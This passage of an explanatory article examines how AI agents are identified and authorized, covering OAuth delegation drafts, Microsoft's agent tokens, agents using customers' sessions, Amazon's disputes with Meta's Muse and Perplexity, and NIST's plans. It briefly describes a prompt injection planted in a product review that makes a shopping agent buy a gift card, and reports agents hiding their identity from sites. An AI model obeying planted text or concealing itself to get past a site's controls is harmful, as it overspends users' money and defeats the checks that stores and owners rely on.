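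Raut's own example shows how the agent can be left out of the access decision. Alice authorizes an agent to book a trip, and the request passes from her company to a booking provider and then to the provider's internal services. For the internal step, a booking tool presents the token, so the tool becomes the current actor and the agent moves into the nested history. The token exchange rule treats earlier actors as informational only, so the internal service shouldn't base its decision on the agent. If the service expects the agent in the outer act claim, as Raut's draft suggests, it would find the booking tool there.

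Auth0, which sells login services to developers, says it adopts the draft. In its on-behalf-of exchange, the user remains the subject, the agent appears in the act claim, and a nested act claim identifies the client where the request began. For Maya, the current actor would be payment-agent and the earlier one invoice-assistant. A companion draft from July, *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026), describes how each actor can sign its own step. Neither draft records the limits that each party set, but the delegation_chain claim can.

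### Microsoft's agent identities

Microsoft names agents without using act. In Microsoft Entra, its identity service for companies, an administrator can give an agent an identity of its own, separate from any user or ordinary application. Microsoft documents three kinds of token for such an agent:

| | For a human user | For the agent itself | Through the agent's own user account |
|---|---|---|---|
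| oid (whose access it is) | The user | The agent | The agent's user account |
| azp or appid (who is calling) | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| idtyp (kind of subject) | user | app | user |
| Where the permissions are | scp | roles | scp |
| xms_act_fct (facts about the caller) | 11, an agent | 11, an agent | 11, an agent |
| xms_sub_fct (facts about the subject) | Not listed | 11, an agent | 13, an agent's user account |

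Microsoft's on-behalf-of tokens identify the agent in the azp claim (appid in older tokens), and the value 11 in xms_act_fct marks it as an agent. McGuinness's rule that azp never identifies the actor applies less well here, because each agent has its own application ID and xms_act_fct shows that the ID belongs to an agent. Several agents sharing one registration would still be a problem, but Microsoft's design lets companies avoid this.

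A non-Microsoft service that checks for the act claim won't find the agent. Even a service that reads Microsoft's claims can miss it, because the xms_act_fct claim can hold several numbers in any order. Microsoft's sample token has "3 9 11", so code that tests whether the claim equals 11 would fail to detect this agent. A service that reads only oid treats the request as Maya's, so the token works as impersonation there.

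To get an on-behalf-of token, the agent submits a credential proving its connection to its blueprint, the parent application under which the company creates agents. It also submits the user's token, which must be addressed to the same blueprint. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* says that Entra rejects a user token meant for another service. This protects against the mismatch Parecki and colleagues warn about, where a client pairs a valid user token with an unrelated agent. But the user's token names only the blueprint, so by itself it doesn't show which of the blueprint's agents Maya was dealing with. She may not have approved any of them, since Microsoft lets an administrator consent instead of the user.

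The word "impersonation" in the third column could mislead readers of this literature. Microsoft's *Agent's user account impersonation protocol* describes how an agent signs in as a user, but the user is an account made for that agent, such as agentuser@contoso.com. Microsoft offers these accounts because some systems accept only user accounts. The agent isn't impersonating Maya, and her payment limit doesn't apply to it. A payments service that checks only idtyp would treat the account as a person's. It would also need to check xms_sub_fct, where the value 13 identifies an agent's user account.

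The on-behalf-of token limits access through scp, a list of delegated permissions much like OAuth scopes. The token also has a claim identifying the agent's parent application, but Microsoft warns services not to grant access based on it, because that would open the resource to every agent created under that application.

### Current status

The OAuth group's standing instructions have caught up with some of this work. According to *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*, a listing from June, the group's new charter has been approved, with its task of authorizing agents listed as "Complex Delegation". The documents themselves are at very different stages:

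| Specification | Can it name the agent? | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity chaining | It carries identity information but sets no rule for agents | Working group draft, put forward as a proposed standard; version 14 is from 2 June |
| Identity assertion grant | Optionally, in act, with no rules for checking it | Working group draft; version 04 is from 21 May and expires on 22 November |
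| Transaction tokens | They identify the software involved | Working group draft; due to go to the steering group in December |
| Transaction tokens for agents | Yes, in act | Individual draft, revised in October |
| Actor profile | Yes, in act, with a label for its kind | Individual draft; expires on 1 November |
| MCP authorization | It has no standard way to do so in the onward call | Published by the MCP project; the company-managed extension has been stable since June, according to the DEV Community post |
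| Microsoft's agent tokens | Yes, in azp or appid, with a marker in xms_act_fct | Microsoft's own product design, not a standard |

The IETF asked for final comments by 11 May on version 10 of the document in the first row, before its steering group decided whether to make it a proposed standard. Four more versions had followed by 2 June. The identity assertion grant builds on that document. An employer that adopts the grant today should expect to write its own rule for naming agents, or to use the actor profile's form before any working group has agreed to it.

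## Where agents still sign in as the user

Every credential described so far is a token from a login server, but many agents never request one. They work in a browser where the user has already signed in, use the user's password, or hold a key that someone copied from a settings page. The service then has no token claims to check.

### What a shop receives

Suppose Maya needs printer toner at home. She asks a shopping agent to buy a cartridge for no more than 60 euros from an online shop where she has an account. When Maya signs in, the shop gives her browser a session cookie, a random string that the browser sends back with every later request. The agent clicks through the same browser, so the order reaches the shop in roughly this form:

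```
POST /checkout
Cookie: session=9c41e7b0
User-Agent: (the name and version of an ordinary browser)

item=toner  quantity=1  card=saved  deliver_to=home
```

The shop looks up the session, finds Maya's account and ships the toner. The request would have been the same if she had clicked the button herself. The agent is impersonating her in the sense that token exchange defines. The "rights context" is everything a signed-in customer can do, so the agent can read years of orders, change the delivery address and charge the saved card.

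Maya gave the agent her 60-euro limit in a conversation that the shop never receives. If a line planted in a product review causes the agent to buy a 400-euro gift card, the shop gets an ordinary order from a signed-in customer. The agent's vendor may have added a program that blocks purchases above the limit, but the shop can't check that the program exists or ran. It therefore has no basis for trusting a careful vendor's agent more than a careless one's.

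Passwords and keys differ from sessions mainly in how long they last and how hard they are to withdraw:

| What the agent holds | Whom the service sees | What the agent can do | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's browser session | Maya | Whatever she can do once signed in | End the session |
| Maya's password | Maya | The same, and start new sessions at any time | Change the password, and update everything else that uses it |
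| A key issued to Maya | Maya | Whatever the key allows | Delete the key |
| A key that a team shares | The team's account | Whatever the key allows | Replace the key for the whole team |

Some services let the owner restrict a key, for example to reading data. A restricted key still doesn't name the agent, but the service enforces limits on what the agent can do with it. Owners can rarely restrict a session or password this way.

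According to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, JPMorgan Chase's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said in October that some agents transfer funds using shared logins and screen scraping. He called these methods "not secure" and said the bank blocks them where it can. He warned that customers who share their credentials could be responsible for what an agent does.

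### Amazon blocks Muse

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent that can shop, send emails and fill in forms. Amazon began blocking it on the evening of Sunday 20 September. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that night that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and that it had first asked Meta to remove its store from the assistant. Meta declined, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). After the block, customers who sent Muse to the store saw a pop-up stating that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke conditions they had agreed to.

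According to Constantin, who draws on several outlets, Amazon complains that Meta never told it Muse would access the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, that it scrapes account data, and that it appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalized shopping pages, which is more a commercial complaint than a security one. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* adds that Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their web requests, and that Amazon called Muse an "undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts".

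Meta hadn't responded to reporters about the block, but its launch announcement had described how Muse handles credentials. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* quotes Meta as writing that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Credentials go into secure storage, and Muse can use them without seeing them. For payments, Muse can generate a single-use card through Link, Stripe's payment service. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* lists further protections that Meta describes: a secure virtual machine, user confirmation before sensitive actions, and a monitoring agent called Sentinel that must approve anything Muse sends online.

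Both accounts of the passwords could be true. Meta could store a customer's password, as Amazon suspects, without the model ever reading it, as Meta claims. Meta's other protections may also work well, but Amazon can't confirm this from the requests it receives, because a purchase that the customer confirmed and Sentinel approved would reach the store in the same form as one that nobody checked.

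Amazon couldn't rely on its robots.txt file, a standard file that lists by name which automated visitors may fetch which pages on a site. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, points out that Muse sent no agent name for the file's rules to match, so Amazon used its Conditions of Use instead.

Fingerprint's *How to Detect Meta’s Muse AI Agent Traffic* goes further than Amazon, claiming that Muse, which runs a real browser on a cloud machine, alters the traits sites use to recognize a browser and suppresses signs of automation. Fingerprint sells software for detecting such agents, so it has a reason to make them sound hard to detect. Its product can only infer that a visitor is Muse, returning the agent's name with a confidence level and listing its identity as "unknown".

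This kind of inference produces errors in both directions. Engadget reports that human-verification prompts at Walmart, one of Meta's retail partners, interrupted Muse even though Walmart didn't intend to stop it. The property site Zillow has acknowledged that its defences sometimes catch agents it permits.

### Amazon and Perplexity in court

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company, has gone much further. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and includes an AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. PPC Land reports, from the company's technical specifications, that login credentials stay on the user's device. The browser makes its requests to Amazon in the user's signed-in session.

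Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that it would not permit agents like Comet's Assistant, and repeated this afterwards. The dispute centres on the user-agent string, the line in each web request that identifies the visiting software. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have revealed the Assistant and let Amazon block it. The parties also dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first identified and blocked the Assistant.

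Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, finding strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, concludes that an agent's access may be unlawful even if the user allowed it.

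The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction on 4 August. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, writing for three judges, reasoned as follows:

1. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool.
2. To access a computer is to enter it. Perplexity's servers exchange data with the user's browser and never communicate directly with Amazon's servers.
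3. So the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity probably does not.
4. The law is mainly a criminal one, so courts resolve any ambiguity in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading could also expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

The panel decided the case on the meaning of "access", so it did not decide whether a user's permission can override the store's refusal. Smith limits the holding to this law and this record, and leaves open whether, on other facts, Perplexity could control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself accesses Amazon's servers. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

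An older case suggests how the court might treat permission when a company itself accesses a site. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the court held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had consented. Smith distinguishes that case partly because the court had assumed access there without discussing it. If Fingerprint's description is right, Muse resembles Power Ventures more than Comet does, because Muse's browser runs in the cloud, not on the customer's computer. The August ruling therefore might not protect Meta. Amazon has declined to say whether it will sue.

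Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling. The court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, the day after it blocked Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint, which Constantin describes as relying on contract law. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

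Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the amended suit. On 1 December a judge dismissed some of the claims but let others proceed, including those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The ruling did not decide who is right on the remaining claims.

### Two questions inside the dispute

Amazon's lawyers and spokespeople usually demand both that shopping agents "operate openly" and that they respect a store's decision not to take part. An agent could meet the first demand but fail the second by identifying itself in every request and continuing to shop after the store had told it to leave.

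| | Must the agent identify itself? | Is the user's permission enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes, in its web requests | No, the store may refuse |
| Perplexity | It didn't identify the Assistant to Amazon | Yes, an agent has its user's permissions |
| Meta | Muse doesn't, according to Amazon | It declined to remove Amazon from Muse |
| District court, March 2026 | The injunction turned on authorization | Probably not, under the anti-hacking law |
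| Ninth Circuit, August 2026 | Described the dispute and didn't rule on it | Not decided, and terms of service still apply |

(Perplexity's position on permission comes from Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*.)

The case for identification seems strong to me. A store that knows an agent is placing an order can ask the customer to confirm it, and can tell the customer later who placed it. But the same information makes it easy to block the agent. As long as a store may refuse any agent for any reason, the agents that identify themselves are the first to lose access, so their vendors have a reason to hide them.

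Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and travel agencies, which deal openly with restaurants and airlines. But a delivery app usually places orders as a separate business, whereas Comet works inside the customer's account. Perplexity compares the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card at checkout with only the user's permission. Safari, however, doesn't choose what to buy.

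Amazon also competes with these agents through its own, including Buy for Me, which purchases from other brands' websites. Amazon says this feature identifies itself and lets brands opt out, so by its own description the company follows the rule it wants others to follow. Engadget reports that eBay's user agreement similarly prohibits buy-for-me agents that lack its permission.

OAuth gives the service the final say over whether an agent gets access. The customer's consent is usually required, but the service's login server can still refuse to register the client or issue it a token. A browser agent needs only the customer's login, so the service can block it only if it can detect it. When stores refuse to offer agents an OAuth route, customers who want to use an agent are in effect left with signing it in as themselves, which doesn't identify the agent.

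### Keeping the password from the model

One partial remedy is to have a password manager, or secure storage like Meta's, fill in the login form. In outline:

1. The agent opens the shop's login page and asks for Maya's credential.
2. Software outside the model checks that the page belongs to the right site, and perhaps asks Maya to approve.
3. That software types the password into the form. The model receives only the fact that the login succeeded.
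4. The shop checks the password and starts a session.
5. The model carries on in that session.

This keeps the password from the model, as Kasselman and colleagues require, and a fake login page gets nothing if step 2 works.

By step 5, however, the agent has the same session it would have had if Maya had typed the password into the chat. It can still buy the gift card or change the delivery address, and the shop's record names only Maya.

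Some sites ask for the password again before a sensitive change, such as a new email address. That check would protect Maya's account only if the software that fills in her password made her approve each use. If the software fills in the password automatically, the agent passes the check as she would.

The single-use card has a similar limit. It hides Maya's real card number from the shop and the agent, and a thief can't charge the single-use number twice. But if her account already has a saved card, an agent in her session could use that card instead.

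### Signing the agent's requests

A user-agent string is plain text, and any program can send any string. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine compares Amazon's requirement to "asking someone to state their name at an unmonitored door". Web Bot Auth, one of the standards that Fingerprint mentions, replaces the bare name with a signature. The company that runs the agent publishes a public key. Its software uses the matching private key to sign parts of each request, such as the site's name and the time, and the site checks the signature against the published key.

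A valid signature would show Maya's shop that the request came from software holding that company's key. The shop would still identify the customer from the session cookie. Together, the signature and cookie resemble a token with Maya in `sub`, the agent's operator in `act`, and a scope covering her whole account. The shop could then see that an agent is acting, but the agent would have as much authority as before.

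The signature also doesn't show that Maya asked for this purchase or that she set a limit of 60 euros. If the company signs for all its customers with one key, the shop can distinguish her agent from other customers' agents only by the account it is using.

The shop can still use the name to decide what to allow. It could let signed agents search and fill a basket but message Maya before taking payment, or trust one operator and not another. Cloudflare, which runs security services for many websites, already lets site owners set separate rules for search crawlers, AI training bots and agents that work for users. Since 15 September, according to Engadget, its default for new domains has blocked agents on pages that show ads. That rule depends on the type of visitor, so it applies however little the agent is trying to do.

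If Muse had signed its requests, it would have addressed Amazon's objection that Muse doesn't identify itself, but not Amazon's request to be left out of Muse.

### How common is this?

Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which nearly half of organizations run agents on shared keys, which suggests that the older methods are widespread inside companies. The figures count organizations, not agents, so a firm with one test agent weighs as much as a firm with a thousand. They also don't cover consumer agents like Muse, which use their customers' logins at other companies' sites.

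Fingerprint writes that "many" web agents now announce themselves or sign their requests, but this is a vendor's impression rather than a count. The services that agents visit could measure this better. A large shop, for example, could take a month of sessions that its detection software attributes to agents and report how many came with a declared name, a valid signature or neither. The count with neither would be an underestimate, because the software would miss the agents that hide best.

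Tool servers would be easier to study because the code for many of them is public. A researcher could randomly sample MCP servers from a public list and record whether each one requires a static key, supports OAuth or needs no login. This would show which login methods the servers accept, but not which ones their users choose.

### What NIST asked

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up the problem in February 2026. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents, and asked for comments until 2 April. The paper is mostly a list of questions. Several of them concern delegation:

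- How should systems handle delegation of authority when an agent works "on behalf of" someone?
- How can an agent prove its authority to perform a specific action?
- How can a company give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do?
- How can a system tie the agent's identity to a person's, so that the person's approval counts?

Maya's "pay everything due by Friday" raises the third question. Booth and colleagues also ask who may see an answer that an agent assembles from several sources, the problem that caused the salary leak described in the OpenID Foundation's white paper.

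The paper lists authorization and access delegation as separate areas of interest. Under delegation, it proposes linking particular users to particular agents so that someone remains accountable. Under authorization, it suggests combining OAuth with access policies to limit what the agent may do. A project that delivered only the delegation part would link Maya to her agent but leave the agent with all her rights.

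NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session scheduled for 10 November. Galluzzo, one of the paper's four named contributors, was to explain what NIST had learned and how the comments had shaped the project, which is still described as "planned" in the notice. NIST intends to produce a practice guide with working examples, which it builds in its laboratories from commercial products.

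The first phase wouldn't help Amazon or Meta because Booth and colleagues limit it to agents inside organizations, where a company controls both the agent and the systems it uses. They exclude external agents from untrusted sources and say only that later phases could cover public-facing agents and those that individuals use.
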